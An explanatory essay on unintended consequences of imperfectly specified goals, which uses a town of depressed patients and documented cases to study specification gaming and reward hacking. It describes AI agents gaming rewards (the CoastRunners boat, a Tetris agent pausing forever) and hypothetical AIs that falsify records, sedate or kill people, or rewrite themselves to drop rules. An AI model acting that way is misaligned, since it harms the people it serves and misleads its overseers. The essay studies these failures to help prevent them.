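# Unintended consequences of AI and genetic engineering: imperfectly specified goals and the case for debate before deployment

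## What an unintended consequence is

An unintended consequence is an effect of a deliberate act that the people who acted did not aim for. It can be welcome, as when a drug for one illness turns out to help with another, but most writers use the term for harm. In artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, people rely on a computer system or a change in DNA to achieve a goal, and the goal they specify leaves out part of what they care about. The system or organism can then do exactly what its makers designed it to do and still leave them worse off. For instance, an AI told to eradicate depression might reduce the number of depressed people to zero by means that nobody would accept. People disagree about how likely such failures are, especially now that AI systems handle ordinary language well. They also disagree about whether organised discussion before deployment (the release of a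 system or organism into use or the environment) would catch many of them.

### Merton's five sources

The problem is much older than either technology. The standard treatment is "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people who act on purpose so often fail to foresee the results, and named five sources of this failure.

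The plainest source of unintended consequences is ignorance. Sometimes the knowledge does not exist, and sometimes gathering it would take more time and effort than the decision seems to deserve. A second source is error, often the assumption that what worked last time will work again, or attention to one part of a situation and neglect of the rest. Merton called the third the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the first result so badly that they do not consider the later ones. Basic values can have a similar effect. When people see an act as a duty, its further results may seem irrelevant, even if those results eventually weaken the value itself. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift produced wealth, which in turn weakened the taste for thrift.

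The fifth source is the self-defeating prediction, in which people respond to a public forecast and so change the situation it describes. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to spread labour organisation, which then slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

More research helps with ignorance and some kinds of error. It helps much less when an urgent interest or a firm value keeps people from looking for consequences they could have found.

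### Unforeseen, accepted or unheard

In 1936 Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. In later work he used "unintended" as if it meant the same, and many social scientists followed him. But a consequence can be unintended and still anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes nausea does not intend the nausea, but she expects it and judges that the benefit outweighs it. It therefore helps to distinguish harm that nobody foresaw, harm that the people in charge foresaw and accepted, and harm that somebody foresaw but the people in charge did not consider.

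The history of asbestos contains all of these. Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and the earliest account of the danger that Gee and Greenberg cite in *Asbestos* dates from 1898. It came from Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain, who reported injuries to workers' lungs and described the jagged, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. Two more reports from women inspectors followed in 1909 and 1910. They appeared in annual volumes that circulated widely among politicians, but according to Gee and Greenberg they were "not refuted but simply ignored". In 1899, a patient told Montague Murray, a London doctor, that he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray reported this to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked it.

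The British government eventually measured the harm in a study published in 1930, which found lung scarring in 66 per cent of workers with twenty years or more in the trade. Dust regulations followed in 1931, and the authorities brought two prosecutions between then and 1968. It is hard to call the harm unforeseen from 1931 onward, because people in charge knew of it and largely tolerated it. The decision to ban white asbestos came in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

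That last comparison comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen such histories, including the asbestos chapter. The collection is good evidence that early warnings can go unheeded but poor evidence of how often they are right, because the warning proved justified in every case. The editors asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution and received none they considered robust, though they listed a few candidates, including the "millennium bug" that many people expected to crash computers in 2000. Merton's fifth source makes such candidates hard to judge. If programmers repair the software because of a warning and nothing crashes, the warning looks foolish afterwards whether or not it was sound.

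The remedy depends on the kind of case. Tests and research can reveal harm that nobody has foreseen. They would have added little in 1906, when the inquiry already had a doctor's evidence and only needed to follow it up. Where the people in charge have knowingly accepted a harm, the argument is about who bears it and whether anyone asked those who do.

### The purpose put into the machine

Merton wrote about people who pursue their own aims. Delegating that pursuit to a machine adds a further difficulty. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed this difficulty in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the next year.

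In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed programs that played checkers. Some used past games to adjust how they evaluated positions, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat their programmers. He concluded that a learning machine can develop strategies that its designer did not foresee and does not understand, and that it can finish the job before the designer has worked out what it is doing. An off switch is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, because a person has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

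In one of his hypothetical examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a learning machine controls a country's missiles. It learns from a war game, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. In both examples, the machine maximizes a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, even after increasing it further stops serving what they want.

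Wiener concluded that people should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want, and not something that only resembles it. Writers on AI have repeated this warning ever since, but they often omit his condition that people cannot effectively interfere with the machine once it has started, because it acts too fast or because its actions cannot be undone. In a slow, reversible process, a badly stated purpose is a nuisance that somebody corrects. Wiener had no accident to report in 1960, so his case rests on reasoning. That reasoning does not depend on the kind of machine, and it also applies to a living organism that nobody can recall after release.

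He also pointed to old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man receives a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending the family £200. The father wishes his son back, something knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to make it go away.

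The other favourite story is the Greek myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind used the myth in a 2018 post to pose the question of how to state what we want, as Analytics India Magazine reported in its summary of their work. Vika (2018) announced the post on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

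The wishes in the two tales go wrong in different ways. Midas asked for too much. His rule covered bread as well as stones, and anyone who thought about it for a minute could have foreseen the trouble. In Jacobs's tale, there was nothing wrong with wanting £200. The harm came from the money arriving by a literal route, which is a way of satisfying the speaker's words that defeats their purpose. Choosing the sum more carefully would not have helped. The stories mislead in one respect, though. In Jacobs's tale, a holy man had put a spell on the paw to teach people not to meddle with fate, so there was ill will, or at least a moral, behind the result, whereas Wiener's bottle factory can go wrong without either.

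### Four links and where they part

It is useful to break the path from wish to result into four links:

1. The intended goal is what the people who start a project want, including what they never put into words.
2. The specification is what they actually give the system or intervention to pursue: an instruction, a reward, a measure, a breeding target or a chosen DNA change.
3. The optimiser or intervention does the work. An optimiser is any process that searches for or selects whatever scores best, such as a training algorithm, a planning program, a breeder or natural selection. Some interventions, such as a single edit to a gene, do not search at all.
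4. The outcome is what then happens in the world.

Ortega and Maini similarly distinguished the "ideal" specification (the wishes), the "design" specification (the blueprint) and the "revealed" specification (the behaviour). The four links also include what happens in the world beyond the system's behaviour, which is where most of the genetic cases go wrong.

A hypothetical cleaning robot shows how each link can fail. The example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), with the robot moved from an office to a family's flat.

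Trouble can start with the goal, before anyone switches on the robot. The parents want a tidy living room, but one means clear floors and the other assumes the half-finished jigsaw will stay where it is. They have never had to settle this, because a person tidying up would have asked.

Suppose the specification rewards the robot for a room in which it sees no mess. The reward leaves out the vase on the side table, so if knocking it over makes the cleaning slightly faster, the robot loses no reward for doing so. The family can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the reward still leaves out the electrical socket and the paint on the walls. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about everything else. They expected the side effects to be bad on average, since a home is already arranged roughly as its owners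 like it and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that than to improve it. "Sees no mess" is also only a proxy for "there is no mess", and the robot could satisfy it by disabling its camera or throwing a rug over the spill. Satisfying a specification in this way, without achieving its purpose, is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the specification is a reward.

The family could try adding a rule against changing anything else, an idea Amodei and colleagues worked through. The simplest version subtracts reward in proportion to $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the room's current state, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. But a robot under that rule will resist changes from any source, including a child who moves a chair. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That works until the robot is carrying a heavy box, when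 doing nothing is no longer safe. Both versions also depend on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing.

Sometimes the family knows the right answer but cannot give it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not a stray phone, and it could settle every doubtful case by asking "is this yours?" The family doesn't want to answer that question two hundred times a day, so the robot has to extrapolate from the few answers it gets.

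An optimiser can fail even with a perfect reward. A robot that learns by trial and error may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. A robot may also bring habits it learned in one place to another where they are unsafe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves from an office to a factory floor, but the same problem could arise in a flat with a crawling baby.

The last gap comes from how people respond to the robot. Suppose it cleans safely and well. The children notice and stop putting their toys away, and within a month there is more on the floor each evening than before. The robot's cleaning changed the situation it was meant for, much as Merton's public predictions did.

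### How an AI system gets its goals

The AI systems that most people now use are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which gives it a command of language and much general knowledge. Then they set it tasks and score its attempts. The score, called the reward, may come from people who compare pairs of answers, usually through a second network trained to imitate their judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In this method, called reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Once the system is in use, its parameters mostly stay fixed, and the developer and the user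 steer it with instructions in ordinary words. Its behaviour therefore depends on two specifications, the reward used in training and the instructions it is given. A user sees only the instructions, but the reward has already shaped how the system responds to them, so a carefully worded request can still produce unwanted behaviour that a poorly chosen reward reinforced.

### What a genetic change alters

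DNA carries hereditary information as a sequence of four chemical letters, about three billion of them in one human set. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a protein or another working molecule, and a variant is a version of the sequence that some individuals carry and others do not. Gene editing changes the letters at a chosen place, and biologists call an unintended change elsewhere an off-target effect. A patient's children do not inherit an edit to the patient's blood or liver cells. Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, can pass to later generations. When a parent carries a single copy of the edit, each child usually has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it (a gene drive is a genetic element that is inherited more often than that). Some diseases follow from a single variant, but most traits that people care about, including height and the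 risk of depression, are polygenic, which means that a great many variants each have a small effect. Upbringing and circumstances matter too. A polygenic score adds up those small genetic effects to predict a trait or the risk of a disease. One variant can also influence several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, the variant that gives some cats an all-white coat also makes them more likely to be deaf, so a breeder who specifies only the coat colour also raises the risk of deafness.

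## The AI told to eradicate depression

Someone who tells an AI to eradicate depression leaves out much more than the cat breeder does. To make the consequences easier to follow, this section uses the example of a town with small, imaginary numbers.

### One town and one number

Each year, the 1,000 inhabitants of a town fill in a questionnaire about how often they have felt hopeless, slept badly or lost interest in things, and their answers add up to a score. This year, 100 people score above the cut-off that doctors treat as a sign of depression. The town's intended goal is for these people to recover, but the specification it gives an AI is to minimize the number of high scores next year.

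Suppose the AI has four plans. It can arrange the best available treatment, which helps half the patients and leaves 50 high scores. It can sedate the whole town so that nobody fills in a form, falsify the forms, or kill the 100 patients, which leaves only the 900 people with low scores to answer. The last three plans each reduce the number of high scores to 0, so they rank equally under the specification, all above treatment.

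The figure of 0 for killing the 100 patients is too low, because many of the other 900 people would be grieving and some would score above the cut-off. Killing all 1,000 people therefore scores better than killing 100. The same is true if the AI has to keep the number low for many years, since some of the 900 would become depressed for ordinary reasons.

Something outside the specification has to break the tie, perhaps the order in which the program examines its plans, or a preference for speed or low cost that the designers added. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of such a goal, in which an AI told to cure cancer weighs how much cancer remains, how fast the plan works and how likely it is to succeed. Because launching the world's nuclear missiles would leave nobody alive to have cancer,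 that plan does best on all three criteria.

In the town, an AI that preferred the method requiring the least effort would probably falsify the records, which might take a few seconds' work in a database. Nobody would die, but 100 people would stay as ill as they were while their neighbours believed they had recovered. Most published examples of this kind end in mass death, which draws attention away from less dramatic failures that an AI would need far less power to cause.

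A literal route does not need to reduce the number of high scores to 0 to be chosen over treatment. The AI picks the permitted plan that leaves the fewest high scores. Treatment leaves 50, so the AI picks it only if it can find no plan that leaves fewer. Persuading 60 of the patients to move to the next town leaves 40, so the AI would not pick treatment.

### Forbidding one route at a time

The obvious remedy is to forbid the bad plans as they come to light.

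| Rules in force | Best of the four plans | High scores left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sedation, falsification and killing, tied | 0 |
| Nobody may die | Sedation and falsification, tied | 0 |
| Nobody may die; no sedation | Falsification | 0 |
| Nobody may die; no sedation; no falsified forms | Treatment | 50 |

Treatment wins in the last row only because the example has just four plans. An AI that can search further could still choose the move to the next town. It could also tell people that a high score will count against them at work, so that they tick the lower boxes themselves and nobody has to falsify a form.

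Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI pursues a goal literally. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher describes Bostrom's example of an AI told to make people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a grin because that is more efficient. If they forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

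Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a similar example in a radio interview that Inverse reported. An AI is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and the easiest way is to get rid of all humans. If its makers forbid killing, it might convince people to have fewer children, which would eventually have the same result. A rule against persuasion is harder to write than a rule against paralysis, because a ban on persuasion would also stop a doctor from convincing a reluctant patient to start treatment.

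A rule of this sort removes one plan without changing how the others rank. However many rules the town adds, any permitted plan that leaves fewer than 50 high scores still ranks above treatment. *Superintelligence FAQ* considers an AI told to cure cancer without killing anybody. The AI could reprogram itself to drop the rule or, if its makers forbid that, build a copy without the rule. It could also release a deadly virus, reasoning that the virus does the killing. A wider rule against causing any death would block real cures as well, because someone among the million people saved will later commit murder. The town's ban on sedation could similarly block real treatments, since some antidepressants make people drowsy.

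That sequence assumes an AI that can rewrite or copy itself and that treats every rule as an obstacle outside its goal. The town could instead build the concern into the goal by adding a penalty for each death to the count the AI tries to minimise. Suppose treatment carries a one-in-ten chance of killing one patient. With a penalty of 10 points per death, treatment scores $50 + 0.1 \times 10 = 51$ and killing the patients scores 1,000, so the AI would choose treatment over killing. With a penalty of 1,000 points, treatment scores 150 and doing nothing scores 100, so the AI would leave everyone untreated. A wide range of penalties avoids both mistakes, which is a point in favour of this repair. But sedation and falsification still score 0 under any penalty, because nobody dies.

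People find it hard to list the bad plans in advance because they never seriously consider most of them. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, gives the example of a man who wants his mother out of a burning building. The device could get her out by blowing up the building. A neighbour who heard the request might help or pretend not to hear, but he would not think of blowing up the building, so the wish sounds much safer than it is.

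Rules work better when there are few possible plans. A program that can only assign appointment slots at the town's clinic cannot sedate anybody, and a careful person could work out in an afternoon how it might misuse the slots.

### What the word "depression" leaves unsaid

A doctor told to eradicate depression would assume much that the instruction leaves unsaid. She would distinguish a woman whose husband died last month from a man who has felt the same way for two years without knowing why, though both might give the same answers on a questionnaire and look identical in a count of high scores. The widow may not want a drug that ends her grief within a week, because she may see grieving as part of having loved her husband.

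The doctor would also ask for consent before treating anyone. The specification doesn't mention consent, so putting an effective drug in the water supply would score better than prescribing it, because the drug would also reach people who would have refused it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, describes a risk similar to the sedation plan, in which an AI might conclude that giving everyone hallucinogenic drugs would be best for the human race. Eden attributes this risk to an AI's ignorance of core human values such as freedom and autonomy.

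A low score also shows only that certain symptoms are absent. Someone can score low and still have no friends and nothing they care to do. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that psychologists have richer measures of well-being. One divides it into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Aliman and Kester think it implausible that a person with a paralysed smile or electrodes in the brain would meet such a standard, and a sedated town would presumably fail it too.

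Another condition is that the patient survives, which is so obvious that nobody would think to write it down. It is also the most dangerous condition to omit, because death is the only certain way to end a person's symptoms.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a general model of this kind of omission. The person who sets the task cares about $L$ features of the world, but the reward function covers only $J < L$ of them, and resources are limited. In the town, $J$ is 1, and an AI that needs resources to bring the count down can take them from anything the reward function omits, much as the cleaning robot could sacrifice the vase.

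### Counting the well instead of the ill

An AI scored on the number of depressed people gains as much from a patient's death as from a cure, because each lowers the number by one. In a similar example from Brookings, a genie grants a wish for world peace by eliminating one side. Using a percentage instead of a count doesn't help. If $d$ of $n$ people are depressed, the death of one depressed person lowers the share from $d/n$ to $(d-1)/(n-1)$, as long as at least one person is well. In the town, the first such death would lower the share from 10 per cent to about 9.9.

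Moral philosophers knew of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim to minimize avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness, a view now known as negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least somewhat before dying naturally. The weapon would prevent that suffering, so on this view the ruler has a duty to use it, and Smart thought any moral theory with that result was badly wrong. According to Knutsson (2019), Ingemar Hedenius had already published the objection in Swedish in 1955, raising it against his own moral theory.

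Popper had two further principles, roughly to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny. Smart gave two reasons why they do not rescue the view, though they might seem to rule out the ruler's act as "nobody may die" rules out killing the patients. First, we object even to benevolent tyranny largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and if the ruler ends the world, nobody is left to suffer. Second, if reducing suffering is the real aim, it should override the other principles whenever they conflict with it. With this second reason, Smart anticipated the trouble with rules that stand outside an AI's goal.

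Smart was criticising a theory of what people ought to do, not predicting anyone's behaviour. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses similar cases to argue that specifying what we want is difficult. According to Santa Clara University's summary of their work, a machine that minimised suffering might painlessly kill everybody, and one that maximised pleasure might hook everybody up to a supply of chemical or neurological experiences.

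Smart thought a theory that counted happiness did better, because killing people also destroys the happiness they would have had. The town can try something similar by counting recoveries (people whose score goes from high to low) or people with low scores. The next table compares these measures with the original.

| Plan | High scores (fewer is better) | Recoveries (more is better) | Low scores (more is better) |
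|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Treat the 100 patients | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Sedate everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill the 100 patients | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Falsify the forms | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Make the other 900 depressed, then treat everyone | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Kill the 100 patients and bring in 100 people who are well | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Treatment scores better than sedation or simple killing on both new measures, so they are an improvement. But counting recoveries gives the AI a reason to create patients. If it first makes the whole town depressed and then treats everyone, it gets ten times as many recoveries as honest treatment would, and 500 people are depressed at the end. Counting low scores removes that incentive, but replacing the patients then scores better than treating them. Choosing embryos with a low predicted risk of depression would also improve later counts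 while leaving today's patients as ill as before. Falsifying the forms scores better than treatment on every measure in the table.

The replacement plan has a counterpart in moral philosophy. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness and maximises the result, would approve of killing everyone if their replacements had even slightly more total well-being. He concludes that such arguments count at least as heavily against traditional as against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism and doubts that positive well-being exists at all, so other philosophers may weigh the two theories differently. But his replacement example doesn't depend on those views, and it shows that counting happiness as well as suffering does not by itself protect the people now alive.

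A richer definition of well-being doesn't protect the townspeople either. Aliman and Kester imagine an AI told to make all people flourish in the full psychological sense. It could kill everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. Or it could carry out a secret genocide until the few people left, unaware of it, all flourish. Aliman and Kester trace the fault to measuring only how the people who exist at the end are doing, without considering what people today think of how that outcome is reached. They propose that people rate the whole sequence of starting point, action and outcome, perhaps after experiencing it in virtual reality. The townspeople would surely reject the killings if they saw them in advance. But people can't rate every possible sequence, and Aliman and Kester accept that such a measure could only be an approximation.

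A more modest repair would tie the measure to particular people. The town could count how many of these 100 patients are alive, have agreed to their treatment and seem well to a doctor who examines them. Killing, sedating or replacing them would not raise the count, and neither would making other people ill. The AI could still mislead the doctor or press patients to agree. It could also take nurses away from the children's ward, because the measure covers nobody outside the 100. The town would be much safer with this measure than with the original, but it would still need somebody to watch how the AI gets its results.

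Russell would rather not treat any such measure as final. He told the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but isn't conclusive, so a machine should also learn from their behaviour. An AI built that way would treat the town's instruction as one piece of evidence and look for more. Depression complicates this approach because it changes the behaviour the AI would learn from. A patient who cancels appointments and stops answering the phone seems to want to be left alone, but he may later be glad that somebody didn't leave him alone.

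### Agents that ended the game

Some simple game-playing programs have satisfied their goals literally, as the AI in the town could, but on a smaller scale. Researchers at DeepMind keep a list of such specification gaming cases, and Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* quotes several of them. In the video game Road Runner, an agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. A program called PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, which resembles sedating the town, since both prevent a bad outcome by stopping all activity. Another agent collected points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items, much as the AI in the town could falsify the forms.

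The Road Runner case most closely resembles the killing plan. If an agent loses points for failing in level 2 but none for never reaching it, it does better by stopping before level 2. Reinforcement learning can find this strategy by trial and error, without anyone suggesting it.

The differences are large. The agent ended its own game and could start again. Its move was easy to make, whereas killing 100 people would take planning and physical means, and other people would try to prevent it. Still, these cases show that optimisers sometimes avoid a bad result by stopping the activity in which it could occur. They can't show how often this happens, because the list leaves out the agents that just played the game.

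### From possible to likely

The town example shows that at least one terrible plan scores better than treatment under the original specification. A single such plan is enough to prove, without any experiment, that the specification will not keep people safe by itself. The designer has to protect them in another way, such as by limiting what the AI can do or requiring a person to approve its plans.

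A real system would act on such a plan only if several conditions were met. It would have to rank plans by the count, and many people doubt that a capable AI would do so, since it would understand what the town meant. It would also have to find the plan, have the means to carry it out, and not be stopped in time. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) likewise treats perverse instantiation as only one part of an argument for catastrophe. Its example is an AI that is told to maximise the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The pictures would be harmless in themselves, but making them would be catastrophic if the best way to do it were to dismantle large parts of the Earth.

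*Superintelligence FAQ* accepts that an AI with only human abilities, told to cure cancer, would have no better option than to become a doctor or go into research. It adds that good behaviour then would not show what the same AI would do with more power. This is a fair warning about tests, but it comes with no estimate of the risk.

Some readers find these scenarios unconvincing. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, collected several of the best-known cases and wrote that he had never seen one where he could say how it would happen. In one, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, an AI with the goal of reducing cancer designs a drug that prevents the disease but years later releases a poison that kills everyone who took it, before they can develop cancer. Kaufman complained that critics can always ask why anyone would build such a system or fail to take some simple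 precaution. Danaher is undecided about whether outlandish possibilities become probable once an AI is advanced enough.

The complaint works well against the killing plan, because no town would give an AI unsupervised power over its inhabitants and a single number to minimise. It is much weaker against falsification, because ordinary office software could have a target for the number of high scores and be able to meet it by editing patient records. Only observing real systems can show how often they do something like this.

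## Specification gaming and the failures it is confused with

Office software that met its target by editing patient records would be gaming its specification. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies the right answers to a homework assignment. They had also collected around 60 cases from AI research. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking would have raised that face, but the arm flipped the red block over, which also raised it and was easier.

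A surprising solution isn't necessarily specification gaming. In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on the same spectrum, because in both cases an algorithm found a solution that nobody expected. They admit that they have no objective way to say where on the spectrum specification gaming begins, so the judgment depends on knowing what the designers wanted.

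### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

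Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best, as the targets in the lagoon did by giving points on every lap. A known safeguard is to make the rewards "potential-based". Roughly, the agent gains points for getting closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving away, so a circle that ends where it began earns nothing.

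This failure was easy to catch because anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it wasn't racing. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, as might training the agent to imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race.

### Five failures that look similar

People sometimes call any AI failure that seems perverse "specification gaming", but different failures need different fixes. In the table, a "yes" points to the failure on the left rather than specification gaming.

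| Failure | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Side effect | Did the system do its task and damage something else on the way? |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Would the specification itself give this behaviour a low score? |
| Incompetence | Would a better optimiser do this less? |
| Misuse | Did the person who set the goal get what they wanted? |
| Plain bug | Would the fault do the same damage if nothing were searching for a high score? |

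A robot that breaks a vase while cleaning has still cleaned the floor, so the broken vase is a side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists side effects and reward gaming as separate problems in its set of small test environments. The distinction is harder to draw for a video site that ranks its clips by how long people watch. Suppose viewers watch more but feel worse. If the company wanted advertising income, it got what it wanted, and the viewers' worse mood is a side effect. If it wanted satisfied viewers and used watching time to measure satisfaction, the same program is a case of specification gaming.

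In goal misgeneralisation, the specification is right but the system learns a different goal that also fit its training. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing, and every training course had a lighthouse beside the finish line. The boat might learn to head for the lighthouse. On a new course with the lighthouse somewhere else, it would sail there and score nothing. The reward would already be correct, so changing it wouldn't help. But Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so in their sense, a set of courses that all have a lighthouse at the finish is a badly specified task. Either way, the fix is to train on more varied courses.

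The burning boat was gaming its specification, although it looked incompetent, because a better optimiser would have circled more efficiently. Suppose instead that the game gave a huge bonus for finishing, and that the agent circled only because it had never reached the finish and discovered the bonus. The circling would then be incompetence, because more exploration would stop it. The designers would still have contributed by placing rewarding targets where an untrained agent would find them first.

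Misuse starts with a person whose aim is harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that teaching a system to follow instructions correctly cannot prevent harm when the instruction is harmful. A clinic manager whose bonus depends on the number of depressed patients might be delighted with software that falsifies forms. Judged by his goal, this is misuse, because he got what he wanted. But the town that employs him wanted its patients to recover, so for the town, both the software and the manager have gamed the specification.

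An ordinary bug does damage whether or not anything is optimising. If the boat game displayed the wrong lap number, for instance, it would do so for every player. A harder case to classify is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming. The designers had assumed that the physics was sound, and the flaw did no harm until a learning algorithm was rewarded for exploiting it. A real system for directing traffic could similarly exploit a security hole in the routing software that its designers had overlooked.

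Some systems could also interfere with the measurement or the reward itself, as the AI in the town does when it falsifies the forms. Researchers call this reward tampering. Some treat it as a separate problem, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. The paper argues that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if what it measures reflects the effects of tampering.

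### When a mismatch matters

Almost every specification differs from the intended goal, and most of the differences are harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki state the condition under which one matters. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing what to do) by the human standard, and $G_S(\pi)$ its value according to the specification. If

$$G_S(\pi) = a\,G_H(\pi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

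with the same $a$ and $b$ for every policy, the two values can differ everywhere and still rank all policies alike. A town that scored recovery out of 100 when its doctors scored it out of 10 would be in this position, and it would choose the same treatments.

The mismatch becomes a defect when at least one of the policies with the highest specified value is unacceptable by the human standard. Whether this happens depends on the available options as well as on the specification. If the AI in the town can only treat people or do nothing, treatment leaves the fewest high scores, so it doesn't matter that the count omits consent and survival. Once the AI can also sedate people, the same count becomes dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki add that such a defect is not enough to predict what a deployed system will do, because permissions or other safeguards may stop the system.

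Their condition is too lenient in that it considers only the policies that score best, and real training often doesn't reach those. Suppose a perfect cure would leave 0 high scores and a mild sedative in the water would leave 5. The specification meets the condition because the best policy, the cure, is acceptable, but a system that discovers only the sedative will still put it in the town's water.

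### Goodhart's law with a noisy measure

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the way proxies fail when they are optimized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and many of the ideas behind it to earlier work, including a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

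Goodhart's law doesn't specify why a measure fails or how badly. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues illustrate some of them with a measure that scores answers partly by their length. In the regressional kind, the measure is noisy, so selecting high scores also selects errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal kind, longer answers are better within the usual range but not far beyond it. In the causal kind, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds length without adding information. In the adversarial kind, someone or something deliberately manipulates the measure.

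The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Suppose the town picks from many treatment programmes by their results in a trial. Each programme has a true benefit $X$, and the trial adds an independent error $Z$. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected true benefit of a programme that scores $s$ is then

$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

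A programme that scores 4 therefore has an expected true benefit of 2. Only about one programme in 430 scores 4 or more, and most of those had good luck as well as a good treatment. The same arithmetic applies when breeders select animals on a trait that only partly reflects their genes.

The town will be disappointed, but it hasn't been harmed. A programme that scores 6 has an expected benefit of 3, which is better than 2. Gao and colleagues note that if this were the only mechanism, true value would always rise with the proxy.

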